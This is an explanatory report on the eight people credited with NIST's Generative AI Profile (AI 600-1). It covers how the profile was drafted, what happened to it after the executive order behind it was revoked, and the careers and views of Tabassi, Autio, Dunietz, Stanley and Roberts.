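# The authors of NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1)

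## What the profile is and who is credited with it

The Generative AI Profile is voluntary US government guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released it on 26 July 2024. Its full title is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, and its number is AI 600-1. NIST credits eight people with it: Chloe Autio, Reva Schwartz, Jesse Dunietz, Shomik Jain, Martin Stanley, Elham Tabassi, Patrick Hall and Kamie Roberts. They included NIST's chief AI adviser and a student.

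NIST is a non-regulatory agency of the US Department of Commerce, so it cannot punish a company for ignoring the profile. Its mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. Tabassi (2024), in a June slide presentation titled *AI Innovation Lab*, described the agency's job as helping industry develop "valid, scientifically rigorous methods, metrics and standards".

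### The framework and its application to generative AI

The profile builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress asked for that framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as NIST notes in a companion roadmap. NIST designed it for organisations of any size in any sector, and announced it in January 2023 as guidance for those who design, develop, deploy or use AI systems.

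The AI RMF divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, who is responsible for what, and how much risk it will accept. Map means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it might help or harm. Measure means testing and tracking the risks that mapping identified. Manage means acting on the results, such as by monitoring a system after release, responding to incidents and retiring a system that performs badly. Each function has numbered subcategories.

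All of this applies to a credit-scoring model as much as to a chatbot. NIST defines a profile as an implementation of the functions and subcategories "for a specific setting, application, or technology". For example, under the general version of subcategory Govern 1.7, organisations should have procedures to phase out AI systems safely. For generative AI, NIST suggests that an organisation shutting down a system also consider data leaking afterwards and users' "emotional entanglement" with the system.

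NIST names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and a footnote roughly groups them by source. Five can come from the technology itself: confabulation (confident but false output, which most people call hallucination); dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias and homogenisation; data privacy; and value chain and component integration, meaning third-party data or models that nobody can trace or has properly vetted. NIST lists five more under misuse by humans: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; information integrity, which covers misinformation and disinformation; information security; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and human-AI configuration, which covers the ways people over-trust a system, avoid it or grow attached to it. The third group, risks to society at large, contains environmental impacts and intellectual property.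 Data privacy appears in all three groups. Over-trust also fits poorly under misuse, since a doctor who relies on a wrong AI summary of a patient's records, one of NIST's own examples of harm, is hardly misusing the system.

NIST included only risks that had some empirical evidence in 2024 and left out speculative ones from more advanced future systems, so parts of the text are dated. On biological weapons, for example, it reported studies in which language models gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine, and it limited that conclusion to the models available at the time of the studies.

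Most of the document, about 35 pages, consists of tables of suggested actions. One of these, MS-2.5-003, is to check the sources and citations in a system's output, both in testing before release and in monitoring afterwards. MS stands for Measure, 2.5 is the subcategory under which an organisation shows that a system it is about to deploy is valid and reliable, and 003 marks the third suggestion in that subcategory. NIST tags the action with a single risk, confabulation. Language models sometimes invent citations to support a wrong answer, so a law firm trying out a drafting tool would look up the cases the tool cited. NIST leaves the firm to decide how many cases to look up and how many fakes would be too many. This is typical of the tables, which suggest many actions but give few standards for judging whether they have been done well.

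The actions also cover the AI RMF unevenly, and many of its subcategories have none. A public working group advised on the profile, and NIST limited the group to four topics, which the document calls "primary considerations". Most of the actions follow from those topics.

Governance, one of the four, means extending an organisation's existing rules to cover generative AI, including models bought from outside suppliers. Content provenance means recording where a piece of text, image or sound came from and how it has since changed, using methods such as watermarks and metadata. NIST is blunter about pre-deployment testing than elsewhere, saying that trying a model on video games or on exams written for humans does not establish that it is valid or reliable in those fields, and that laboratory results may not carry over to real use. It suggests supplementing such tests with structured public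 feedback, which includes field testing (studying how people use a system under realistic conditions) and red teaming (deliberately searching for flaws). On incident disclosure, NIST found no formal channel for reporting AI incidents. Several public databases collected them, but their operators decided case by case what to include, some of them by the amount of press coverage.

### From working group to publication

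NIST started the working group in June 2023, five months after the AI RMF came out and four months before any presidential order called for a profile. It was an open group of volunteers that worked through a virtual workspace. NIST describes the group's purpose as gathering input from many kinds of stakeholders to inform the agency's approach. It does not describe the group as drafting the text.

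On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI within 270 days. NIST was now under a legal instruction to complete what had been its own project. Tabassi's slides list 26 July 2024 among the agency's due dates.

A public request for information followed in December 2023 and closed in February. The first public draft came out on 29 April 2024, one of four drafts that the Commerce Department announced that day, according to JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*. The comment period ended in June. NIST's Editorial Review Board approved the final text on 25 July, and the agency released it the next day, which was the deadline. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*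 (2025) page lists four publications released that day. In a later presentation to its outside advisory committee, NIST counted five products under the order, including the testing software Dioptra.

### The credits

The profile has no byline. In the acknowledgments, NIST thanks "the community" for comments and contributions. As part of that community it names the working group and "NIST staff and guest researchers", followed by eight names in alphabetical order, from Autio to Tabassi.

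NIST's online publication catalogue lists the same eight people as authors. Its entry, titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), names them in the order Autio, Schwartz, Dunietz, Jain, Stanley, Tabassi, Hall, Roberts. The order is not alphabetical, and in many research fields the first name belongs to whoever did most of the work, so Autio may well have had the largest hand in the drafting. But this inference is weak, because NIST gives no rule for the order and it may only reflect how someone filled in the database. It is weaker still for the names lower down. Tabassi, the most prominent of the eight at NIST, is sixth, which could reflect a smaller share of the writing, a supervisor's modesty or nothing at all.

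The agency sometimes publishes more detail than this about contributors. NIST (2025), a report on attacks against machine-learning systems, has an "Author Contributions" section, which the profile lacks. The profile's credits don't link any risk, action or passage to a particular person.

NIST formally attributes the profile to eight people, but others also shaped it. In Appendix A, which sets out the four considerations, NIST thanks nine "NIST staff" who led the working group: George Awad, Luca Belli, Harold Booth, Mat Heyman, Yooyoung Lee, Mark Przybocki, Reva Schwartz, Martin Stanley and Kyra Yee. Only Schwartz and Stanley are also among the eight. The other seven helped to produce the considerations that inform the suggested actions, but they are not listed as authors in the catalogue. Volunteers and members of the public who sent comments also contributed.

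"Staff and guest researchers" covers several working arrangements, and NIST does not say in the profile which applied to each of the eight. Most can be identified from other records, though some of those records are undated or later than 2024. In the June 2024 slides, Tabassi listed the team for ARIA, a NIST programme that tests AI applications, with Schwartz as its lead. The slides list Hall as an "associate", someone who works with NIST without being a federal employee, and Jain as "pathway", after the federal Pathways programme for students and recent graduates. Hall's regular post was assistant professor at George Washington University, according to TechTarget's contributor biography, *Patrick Hall*.

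NIST's *Search Publications by* page for Autio has the tag "Ctr", for contractor, in its heading. The tag is undated, but NIST's *AI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division Staff* list of November 2026 gives Autio the same tag and lists Dunietz as "Fed", a federal employee. NIST's *Search Publications by* page for Stanley also has the tag "Fed". Stanley may have been on loan to NIST, since the *Biography* (2025) from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC) describes Stanley as an official of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on assignment to NIST to spread the use of the AI RMF.

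| Name, in catalogue order | Status in 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chloe Autio | Contractor, by an undated tag | NIST |
| Reva Schwartz | NIST staff; lead of ARIA | NIST; Tabassi |
| Jesse Dunietz | Not stated for 2024; federal employee in November 2026 | NIST |
| Shomik Jain | Student, on the Pathways programme | Tabassi |
| Martin Stanley | NIST staff; federal employee by an undated tag, possibly on assignment from CISA | NIST; NIST; SERC |
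| Elham Tabassi | Chief AI Advisor at NIST | Tabassi |
| Patrick Hall | Associate; also a university professor | Tabassi; TechTarget |
| Kamie Roberts | Not stated | |

### Standing in late 2026

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed NIST to write the profile. The revocation did not withdraw the profile. NIST had finished it six months earlier, and following it had always been voluntary.

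NIST has changed how it introduces the profile, but not the profile's text. In January 2025, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page still described the profile as "developed in part to fulfill" the October 2023 order. The June 2026 version of the page omits that clause but leaves the rest of the sentence, on how the profile can help organisations, unchanged. The profile itself still mentions President Biden's order in the first sentence of its introduction. Its front matter also refers to the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body. In *NIST Announcements*, Craig Burkhardt (2025), then NIST's acting director, told the agency's advisory committee in June 2025 that the Commerce Secretary had decided to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

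The White House challenged the content more directly on 23 July 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan. In a notice above the online copy of the AI RMF's *Executive Summary* (2023), NIST reports that the plan tasked it with revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's summary of the instruction mentions the AI RMF but not the profile. Applying the instruction to the profile would require more than minor wording changes. NIST's definition of the information integrity risk includes misinformation, and the section on environmental impacts discusses carbon emissions from training and running models. One suggested action calls for risk teams that reflect a range of demographic groups, and a list of governance measures in the appendix includes "workforce diversity".

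In August 2026, more than a year later, the same notice still listed a new version of the AI RMF as "in progress", with no publication date. NIST had promised in 2024 that future revisions of the profile would add more subcategories, risks and actions, but the July 2024 release was still the only version on the June 2026 page. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a separate profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

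The profile's name no longer matches government usage. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI". The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey explained the next day, in *AI by any other name*, that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. By then NIST had retitled its main page on the subject *Super intelligence* (2017), though the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. NIST may also rename other documents as it revises them. In November, NIST (2026) issued a new draft of its report on attacks against machine learning, changing the report's number from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102 and calling the systems it covered "SI systems".

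## Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's AI programme

Elham Tabassi ran the NIST programme that produced the profile. In autumn 2023 she told two House subcommittees, in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, that she led the agency's work on trustworthy and responsible AI. By then she had worked at NIST for 24 years and had spent much of that time measuring how well computers recognise people.

Tabassi trained as an electrical engineer at Sharif University of Technology in Iran and Santa Clara University in California. She joined NIST in 1999 as a bench scientist, according to *Elham Tabassi*, a biography published by Brookings, the think tank where she now works. Her field was biometrics, the identification of people by traits such as fingerprints and faces. She invented an algorithm for scoring the quality of a fingerprint image, and it has since become a global standard. The score lets a border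 officer retake a smudged print immediately instead of finding out later that it matches nobody.

She rose to chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and then to associate director for emerging technologies. In 2018 she led the creation of the agency's AI Innovation Lab, and she was later lead author of the AI RMF. The profile takes its four functions and its subcategories from that framework, so Tabassi shaped the profile regardless of how much of its text she wrote. In 2024, while NIST was drafting the profile, she was the agency's chief AI adviser and chief technology officer of the new US AI Safety Institute.

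### Why NIST began the profile

Tabassi described the profile's origin in Washington AI Network's *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024) on 7 May 2024, eight days after the first draft came out. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, when NIST was finishing the AI RMF. She said her team already knew of programs that turned written prompts into realistic images, and had tried to write a framework that would not quickly become outdated. Then chatbots came to dominate discussion of AI, and NIST had to find out whether its new guidance still held.

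NIST interviewed outside experts about whether the AI RMF needed immediate changes. They said it was still relevant, but that NIST also had to learn about the risks that were unique to generative AI or that generative AI made distinctly worse. NIST therefore left the framework unchanged and set up the public working group to study those risks. The executive order arrived while that work was under way. According to Tabassi, it "supercharged" the effort and set a deadline.

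The dates support this sequence, since the working group began four months before the order. Tabassi is the only source for the expert interviews. She did not say how many people NIST asked, who they were or whether any of them wanted a rewrite, and NIST had reason to welcome the answer it got because it had just published the framework. Still, her account explains why the profile supplements the AI RMF rather than replaces it.

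When an audience member asked about foreign governments spreading AI-made images before the 2024 presidential election, Tabassi described NIST's work more narrowly than the draft did. She said that "our work doesn't get into misinformation and disinformation" and pointed to CISA, the cybersecurity agency, as one that did. Yet the profile's information integrity risk covers both, and she listed it among the twelve risks a few minutes later. She probably meant that NIST helps people trace where content came from but does not judge whether it is true. In July 2025, the White House nevertheless told NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF.

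### Risk management as a route to innovation

Tabassi disagreed with the claim, which she often heard, that safety work gets in the way of innovation. Her first reason was that the AI RMF defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and its consequences, which can be good or bad. Managing risk therefore means pursuing the benefits of AI while limiting the harms, and taking into account "the risk of not using AI". By this reasoning, a hospital that turns down a tool for reading scans should count the tumours the tool would have caught as well as the errors it would have made.

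The definition is coherent, but NIST made little use of its positive half in the profile, where all twelve risks are harms. The closest NIST comes to the risk of not using AI is in human-AI configuration, which includes people avoiding a system they would benefit from using. When someone in the audience asked Tabassi for examples of positive and negative risks, she gave several harms and one benefit, broader access to resources. Tabassi lets organisations weigh benefits against harms, but they get little help in doing so.

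Her second reason is better because it rests on experience. When NIST measures how a technology fails, developers learn what to fix. NIST began testing automated fingerprint identification in the 1960s and later extended the work to faces, irises and voices. Tabassi told the Washington AI Network that in NIST's first series of face recognition tests, the algorithms failed if the person was not looking directly into the camera. The tests measured that failure, which led researchers to rethink their approach, and the problem has since been solved.

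In the congressional testimony, Tabassi cited a similar case from text search. At NIST's long-running Text Retrieval Conference, research groups test their search methods on shared collections of documents. A 2010 NIST study estimated that without the conference, Americans would have spent 3.5 billion more hours using search engines between 1999 and 2009. The figure deserves some caution because NIST was estimating the value of its own programme.

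It is less clear how much of this applies to generative AI. Cameras, training data and computing power all improved during the years of the face recognition tests, so the tests can't account for all of the progress. More importantly, face recognition has a right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Most of the profile's twelve risks have nothing comparable. NIST did find one generative task with a right answer. In a contest it announced alongside the April 2024 drafts, some entrants' algorithms wrote text and others tried to tell whether a human or a machine had written it. But when the interviewer asked whether hallucinations, one of the best-known failures of chatbots, were declining, Tabassi said only that this would be good news and that NIST had not yet run the test, so the agency still lacked the measurement on which her argument depends.

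Tabassi told Congress that accuracy alone cannot show whether a system should be used, and that tolerance for error should fall as the possible harm grows. A false match that unlocks the wrong phone is less serious than one that leads to an arrest. In another interview in 2024, she explained that NIST measures accuracy, security or privacy but leaves others to decide how accurate or private is enough, because the answer depends on the use. This helps explain why the profile suggests many actions but sets few thresholds.

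Tabassi did want somebody to settle the thresholds. She said legislators write that AI must be safe and non-discriminatory without explaining what those words mean or how to test for them. Without technical standards, judges would have to decide, and she thought that was a worse way to do it. This was also part of her case for the global standards plan that NIST was then drafting.

### Testing in use and revising the guidance

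Tabassi made her career in laboratory testing, but she argued that it was not enough for AI. A laboratory test runs prepared data through a system outside its usual setting. Such tests give a baseline of what the system can do and where it fails, and she considered them necessary. But an AI system's behaviour also depends on who uses it and where, so some problems appear only in use. She compared field testing to the trials that regulators expect for new drugs. NIST took the same position in the profile's section on pre-deployment testing, and was preparing to run its own field tests in ARIA.

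As one example, Tabassi described three kinds of bias to Congress: computational bias, which comes from unrepresentative data or from the algorithm; human bias, in how people interpret a system's output; and systemic bias, which comes from institutions and society. Most existing methods address computational bias. But even a perfectly representative sample of a society will reproduce that society's unfairness, so a system trained on data that passes a test for balance can still treat people unfairly.

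Tabassi acknowledged that field testing has a practical weakness, because a general-purpose chatbot has far too many uses for anyone to test each in its own setting. Her only solution in 2024 was standardised methods that many organisations could apply for themselves.

She also expected the first answers to be wrong in places, so she argued for constant revision. NIST would write guidelines, run evaluations according to them, and use the results to find gaps in the guidelines. She called the ideal "evergreen" guidance. NIST planned to revise the AI RMF every three to five years and its online companion playbook, which gives practical advice on each subcategory, every six months.

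Events have not followed that plan very closely. NIST had not revised the profile by June 2026, even though Tabassi had said the technology was moving faster than evaluation, standards or policy could keep up. The revision of the AI RMF falls within her three-to-five-year window, but the announced reason was the White House's instruction, not a test result.

### Consultation and who "has the pen"

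NIST prides itself on consulting openly, and Tabassi described how it does so. The agency publishes a request for information, holds workshops, releases drafts and reads the comments. For the AI RMF, it also held listening sessions with students at community colleges and minority-serving institutions. It sought out psychologists, sociologists and philosophers as well as computer scientists. The working group on generative AI was open to anyone who signed up, apart from some security restrictions on foreign nationals, and by autumn 2023 it had about 1,000 participants.

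Tabassi recalled that during work on the AI RMF, civil society groups wanted public audits and demanding transparency rules, while technology developers wanted protection for their intellectual property. Asked how NIST reached a consensus, she said that the agency "has the pen" and decides where the text should go. She declined to call the result a middle ground. NIST also had to consider whether a proposal was scientifically sound, whether organisations could carry it out now and whether it would soon be out of date. Afterwards it explained its choices and tried to win people over, because the guidance is voluntary.

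These two points are consistent if consultation provides evidence and labour rather than votes. Tabassi told the Washington AI Network that NIST was short of people and hours, and that hundreds of outside comments in effect enlarged its staff. Such comments can change a text. NIST started from the OECD's definition of an AI system and altered it after public comments, and the OECD then adopted some of the alterations. Tabassi's remark about the pen concerned the AI RMF, but if NIST worked the same way on the profile, which seems likely, the 1,000 volunteers supplied material and a much smaller group chose what to keep.

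Some critics of AI risk management think that frameworks of this kind favour technical experts and large firms, however widely the drafters consult. Under voluntary guidance, a company identifies its own risks, picks its own tests and decides how much remaining risk to accept. An AI company gives this work to its existing staff, mostly engineers, who will naturally test the model, adjust it and test it again. The scores may improve without reducing harm to people outside the company, since harm often comes from a combination of the model, the organisation using it and the circumstances of the person affected. The critics compare this with Hurricane Katrina. New Orleans's new flood defences cost $14.5 billion, but weak public services had contributed to the deaths there as well as the broken levee.

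These critics would start from a particular harm and ask who is best placed to prevent it. With fake sexual images of real people, for example, a model's developer can filter what the model produces, but organisations that work with victims know far more about the images already in circulation. The builders of training datasets can screen out images that victims have reported, and payment companies can refuse to serve the websites that sell them. A developer managing its own risks would be unlikely to arrange all of this.

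The criticism applies less to NIST than to most. Tabassi insisted that AI was sociotechnical, and the profile covers risks from particular uses and from whole industries as well as from models. But testing was narrower in practice. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which had made Tabassi its chief technology officer that year, tested two commercial models with its British counterpart, relying mainly on benchmarks the industry already used.

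Consultation answers perhaps half of the objection. It let people whom an engineering team would not have thought to ask influence what NIST recommended. But a student who spoke at a listening session has no say when a bank decides that its chatbot is safe enough, and NIST cannot make the bank consult one. Large firms probably had an advantage in the consultation too, since they can pay employees to attend months of meetings. Tabassi wanted guidance that an organisation without an AI governance department could use, but 35 pages of suggested actions are a lot for a small business to work through. Only legislators and regulators could require companies to involve outsiders, so much of the criticism should be directed at them.

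### At Brookings

Brookings (2025) announced on 30 January 2025 that Tabassi would direct its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, and she started on 10 March. The announcement came ten days after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Brookings did not say why she left NIST.

Her later work is on AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, summarise an October 2025 workshop of more than 40 experts. This joint account of a group discussion is weaker evidence of Tabassi's own opinions than the interviews are. It repeats her 2024 view that benchmarks cannot replace trials with real users. Agents make the problem worse because they may behave differently each time they run, so a single score can mislead, and because their early mistakes can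 compound over a long task. The summary also recommends monitoring agents after release, because their behaviour may change as their surroundings do.

The purpose of measurement has shifted, though, from improvement to governance. In 2024 Tabassi said that people can't improve what they cannot measure. The 2026 summary opens with "We cannot govern what we cannot measure", then covers legal liability, auditable records and funding for independent evaluators. At NIST she had stressed that the agency neither regulated nor certified anything. She and her colleagues now treat certification as an unsolved problem, because a certifier has little evidence to rely on if benchmark results don't predict how an agent will behave in use. Their interest in outside assessors also brings Tabassi closer to the critics of company-run risk management. The shift may reflect her new job more than a change of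 mind, since an official at a non-regulatory agency is badly placed to discuss how regulation should work.

Tabassi now also takes part in debates about the speculative risks that NIST kept out of the profile. In September 2026 she joined the Brookings podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, which covered runaway AI, government regulation and the US-China technology race.

Her faith in measurement has critics. Gasser (2026), in *AIs Measurement Trap*, argues that the tests used to check AI models come from the same industry as the models, and that the same competitive pressures shape both. Tabassi and colleagues accept part of this, warning that once a benchmark becomes a target, developers may raise their scores without improving their systems. Better tests will not remove that incentive if the companies being tested also control the testing. The face recognition evaluations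 had some protection against it because the agency that ran them had no product to sell.

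## The policy and standards contributors: Autio, Dunietz, Stanley and Roberts

Chloe Autio, Jesse Dunietz and Martin Stanley, who worked on the profile with Tabassi, came from policy, standards and cybersecurity rather than measurement. Autio advises organisations on AI policy, Dunietz leads NIST's work on AI standards, and Stanley has worked on getting organisations to use the AI RMF. Kamie Roberts also contributed to the profile, and to a plan for international standards that NIST released the same day.

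### Chloe Autio

Autio was a director of public policy at the chipmaker Intel, where she led development of its responsible AI programme, according to *Chloe Autio*, a biography published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank she advises. She then helped build the policy practice at the Cantellus Group, a consultancy, before working independently.

In October 2023, shortly before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Autio gave a long interview to Intel's podcast InTechnology. She thought governments and companies should start from their existing rules for privacy, cybersecurity and risk management rather than treat AI as an entirely new problem. But she said foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, did raise new difficulties. A company that assembles an ordinary dataset can list where the data came from, check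 whether people consented and look up the rules for its industry. Developers train foundation models on millions or billions of sources, including old posts by people who did not understand who could read them. A company that builds such a model into its product can hardly repeat those checks. The profile's value chain risk covers much the same problem.

She advised organisations to ask first whether they needed AI at all. Public officials told her that vendors constantly offered them new tools, some for problems that didn't require AI. She advised organisations that did need AI to decide whether to build or buy it, what data to use, whether they needed a licence or new consent, and who would own the output.

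Autio was less hopeful about some methods that NIST later recommended. She said watermarks would do little about election misinformation. Google DeepMind's watermark, for instance, marked only images made with Google's own tool, and people might believe a fake even if it carried a mark. She also said that after years of talk about responsible AI, companies still had "really no incentive" to take the work seriously. NIST, whose guidance is voluntary, cannot supply that incentive. Autio did not favour the main alternative under discussion either, a new federal agency that would license the most powerful models. She thought only companies with a lot of money could comply, and she doubted that Congress could create the agency.

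Autio complained that senators were spending their time on catastrophic risks when biased software was already turning people down for loans. She was talking about the models of 2023, which were far weaker than today's. NIST similarly left speculative risks out of the profile, but this doesn't show that Autio was responsible for that choice.

Chloe Autio's later talks have been about practice. Her speaker page at the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, lists a 2024 session on lessons from using the AI RMF and a 2025 session on AI impact assessments, in which an organisation works out a system's likely effects before using it. The profile is the only publication under her name in NIST's catalogue.

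### Contributors with other clients

NIST's *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust Symposium Speaker Biographies* (2024), published two months after the profile, lists clients of Autio's consultancy, including NIST, the Defense Department, startups, trade associations and "Fortune 50 AI companies", meaning AI companies among the 50 largest in the United States. She therefore helped write guidance for an industry in which she also had clients.

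NIST has good reasons to bring in outsiders. Tabassi said the agency was short of staff and time, and someone who has built a responsible AI programme inside a large company knows which recommendations its employees would follow. Other outsiders besides Autio included Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who advised the US AI Safety Institute, and Mark Latonero, a Georgetown University research professor who joined NIST as a senior policy adviser, as ExecutiveGov reported. Reich, however, was on leave from Stanford, while Autio's consultancy was still serving companies.

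A consultant in that position might favour recommendations her clients already follow, perhaps without noticing. She might also gain from guidance so complicated that companies have to pay someone to explain it. These incentives conflict, so readers can infer little from her client list alone about how it might have affected the text, if it did at all. There is no public evidence that any client influenced the profile or that Autio acted improperly. NIST also published a draft for public comment, and its review board approved the final version.

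NIST could have been more transparent, though. It disclosed the consultancy in the biography but did not name the companies, and the profile itself lists Autio among "NIST staff and guest researchers" without mentioning other work. A short statement of each contributor's relevant clients would have let readers judge for themselves.

### The value chain and Meta's Open Loop

The biographies were for a symposium that NIST held at George Washington University on 24 and 25 September 2024. The agenda, in NIST's *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust* (2024), lists Autio, Dunietz and Stanley as moderators of separate panels. Moderators mostly ask questions, so the panels are better evidence of what each person worked on than of what each believed.

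Autio's session was the closest to the profile. It covered managing generative AI risks across the value chain, which is everyone involved in making, supplying and running a system. Suppose one company collects data, another trains a model on it, a third turns the model into a medical chatbot, and a hospital offers the chatbot to patients. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, any of the four might have been able to prevent the mistake, but each might have assumed that another would.

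*Beyond the binary*, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's account of the symposium, reports that panellists thought organisations could often decide in advance who should manage which risk, because AI development usually follows a predictable sequence. The panellists saw detailed contracts as the first step, but expected them to fall short where many suppliers, platforms and users interact.

Companies that had tried NIST's guidance seem to have found the division of responsibility harder. One of Autio's panellists, Taja Naidoo of Meta, worked on Open Loop, a Meta programme in which companies try out a policy and report what is unclear or unworkable. Its US exercise began in November 2023 in partnership with the consultancy Accenture. According to Meta's *Generative AI Risk Management*, 40 companies took part in the first phase, which ran from January to April 2024 and dealt with red teaming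 and the risks of AI-generated content. NIST published the first draft of the profile on 29 April, so that phase can have tested little or none of it.

A second report in November 2024 gave the companies' views on the draft. The companies wanted NIST to define the actors in the value chain and their roles and responsibilities. They also wanted international standards to be flexible enough for a company to make decisions based on how it used generative AI.

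The first request is more useful to NIST. A hospital that buys a chatbot can ask the supplier for test results more confidently if published guidance assigns testing to the supplier. Flexibility is reasonable too, since a chatbot that recommends films needs less testing than one that recommends drugs, but companies that simply wanted fewer obligations would also ask for it. Meta develops AI models itself, and some participants were in the business of AI risk and assurance. Open Loop is decent evidence of where companies found the draft unclear, but it was not designed to measure whether following the profile reduces harm.

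### Jesse Dunietz

Dunietz has a doctorate in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University and researched how computers process language, including at Google. He has also trained hundreds of researchers to explain science to the public. Before joining NIST, he held a fellowship at the State Department, where he led its international work on AI and human rights. His title at NIST is AI standards, policy and international engagement lead, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Jesse Dunietz*.

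NIST released AI 100-5, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, on the same day as the profile. NIST's *Search Publications* page lists Dunietz, Tabassi, Latonero and Roberts as its authors. A bank or a software company can use the profile to manage its own systems, while AI 100-5 is a strategy for how the United States should help develop international standards and get other countries to adopt them.

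*The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST slide presentation from March 2026, uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a standard, which requires consensus and the approval of a recognised body. NIST could write the profile and decide its final text because it is a guideline, whereas on a standards committee the agency is one participant among many. Standards take more work, but a buyer can write one into a contract and an auditor can check whether the supplier has met it, which would be difficult with a long list of suggested actions.

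In AI 100-5, NIST ranked topics by how ready the science was for standards. Eversheds Sutherland lists eight that NIST considered ready, including terminology, measurement methods, the origins of digital content, and incident response. NIST thought that explainability, the ability to say why a system produced a particular output, still needed basic research, and it placed energy use between these two groups. The profile includes environmental impacts among its twelve risks. This is consistent with AI 100-5, because a company can start saving electricity before anyone agrees on the best way to measure it, while a standard written too early could commit a whole industry to a poor measurement.

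Dunietz moderated the symposium's panel on standards, whose members came from an industry association, two non-profits and the US committee on AI standards. Eversheds Sutherland reported that industry and civil society speakers at the event agreed that the topics should be addressed in order of priority. They also wanted more kinds of people involved.

Writing standards quickly is difficult when many people take part, because each of them has to be persuaded. NIST is trying to combine speed with broad participation through a pilot called Zero Drafts. It picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes a full draft before submitting the text to a standards body. People who can't spend years on a committee can comment on the early versions. The pilot covers two topics, and in March 2026 NIST was still writing the drafts.

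The main international committee on AI standards, run jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is now working on some of the profile's subjects. In the profile, NIST found no formal channel for reporting AI incidents. NIST is the editor of the committee's planned data format for incident reports, and it contributes to standards on red teaming and the risks of generative AI. A common format would make reports easier to compare, but it would not require anyone to file them.

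Attention had moved to AI agents by May 2026, but Dunietz told a conference in Washington on 6 May that organisations were still deploying predictive systems, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. He said the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate even these systems (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026). Autio had made a similar complaint about policymakers in 2023. For Dunietz the problem was practical, because the same small community must now write standards for predictive, generative and agentic systems at once.

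He also wanted researchers to evaluate the evaluations themselves. His example was NIST's contest between AI generators and detectors, which he said also improves the agency's measurement methods. He thought this kind of research would provide the basis for later standards. But an agent that spends an hour changing a company's software is harder to score than a deepfake detector, because several results may be acceptable and the agent could do damage in many ways while reaching one of them.

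### Martin Stanley

Stanley was an executive at two communications companies, UUNET and Vonage, before he entered government. He led the cybersecurity programme for the Food and Drug Administration's own systems and the emerging technology and research programme at CISA. In 2024 his job at NIST was to encourage organisations to apply the AI RMF in their ordinary work, which NIST called "operationalization".

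An agency that wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits has to name an official who can switch it off, work out what happens to someone who misses a payment because of a wrong answer, test the chatbot on questions people actually ask, and decide how many errors are acceptable. The AI RMF covers these matters under its four functions, but the agency must still find the staff and make the decisions. Panellists at the symposium recommended NIST's online playbook for fitting the framework to an organisation's procedures.

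Stanley moderated the panel on using the AI RMF in government. It included Matthew Johnson, the Defense Department's head of responsible AI; Mike Horton, the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer; and Diane Staheli of the National Security Council. The fourth panelist was from BSA, a software industry group. NIST's agenda lists BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, but the group's *NIST Symposium* (2024) page lists Shaundra Watson, a senior policy director, who was probably a late replacement.

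Unlike the companies that use NIST's guidance, federal agencies take orders from the White House. In 2024 its budget office required every agency to publish a plan for complying with its rules on AI governance and risk management. Johnson also chaired a group of officials developing a recommended process for meeting the White House's requirements. For people in these jobs, the voluntary AI RMF was a possible way to meet requirements they already had. Soon after the symposium, the budget office issued detailed guidance on buying AI. Autio had said a year earlier that the government had few rules on the subject.

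### Kamie Roberts

NIST lists only Roberts, Dunietz and Tabassi as authors on both the profile and AI 100-5. Its catalogue has a second entry for AI 100-5, dated 29 April 2025, which names Dunietz, Latonero and "Kathleen Roberts" (probably the same Roberts) but not Tabassi, who had moved to Brookings the month before.

The catalogue lists no job title for Roberts and does not record who did what on either document. One is advice to organisations and the other is a diplomatic and standards strategy, so Roberts, who worked on both, may well have been coordinating NIST's policy work rather than supplying expertise on a particular risk. But Roberts could also have written or edited substantial parts of either one.

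## The measurement researchers: Reva Schwartz, Patrick Hall and Shomik Jain

Reva Schwartz, Patrick Hall and Shomik Jain study how to measure what AI systems do. They also worked on ARIA, the programme through which NIST began to act on Tabassi's argument for testing AI with the people who use it.

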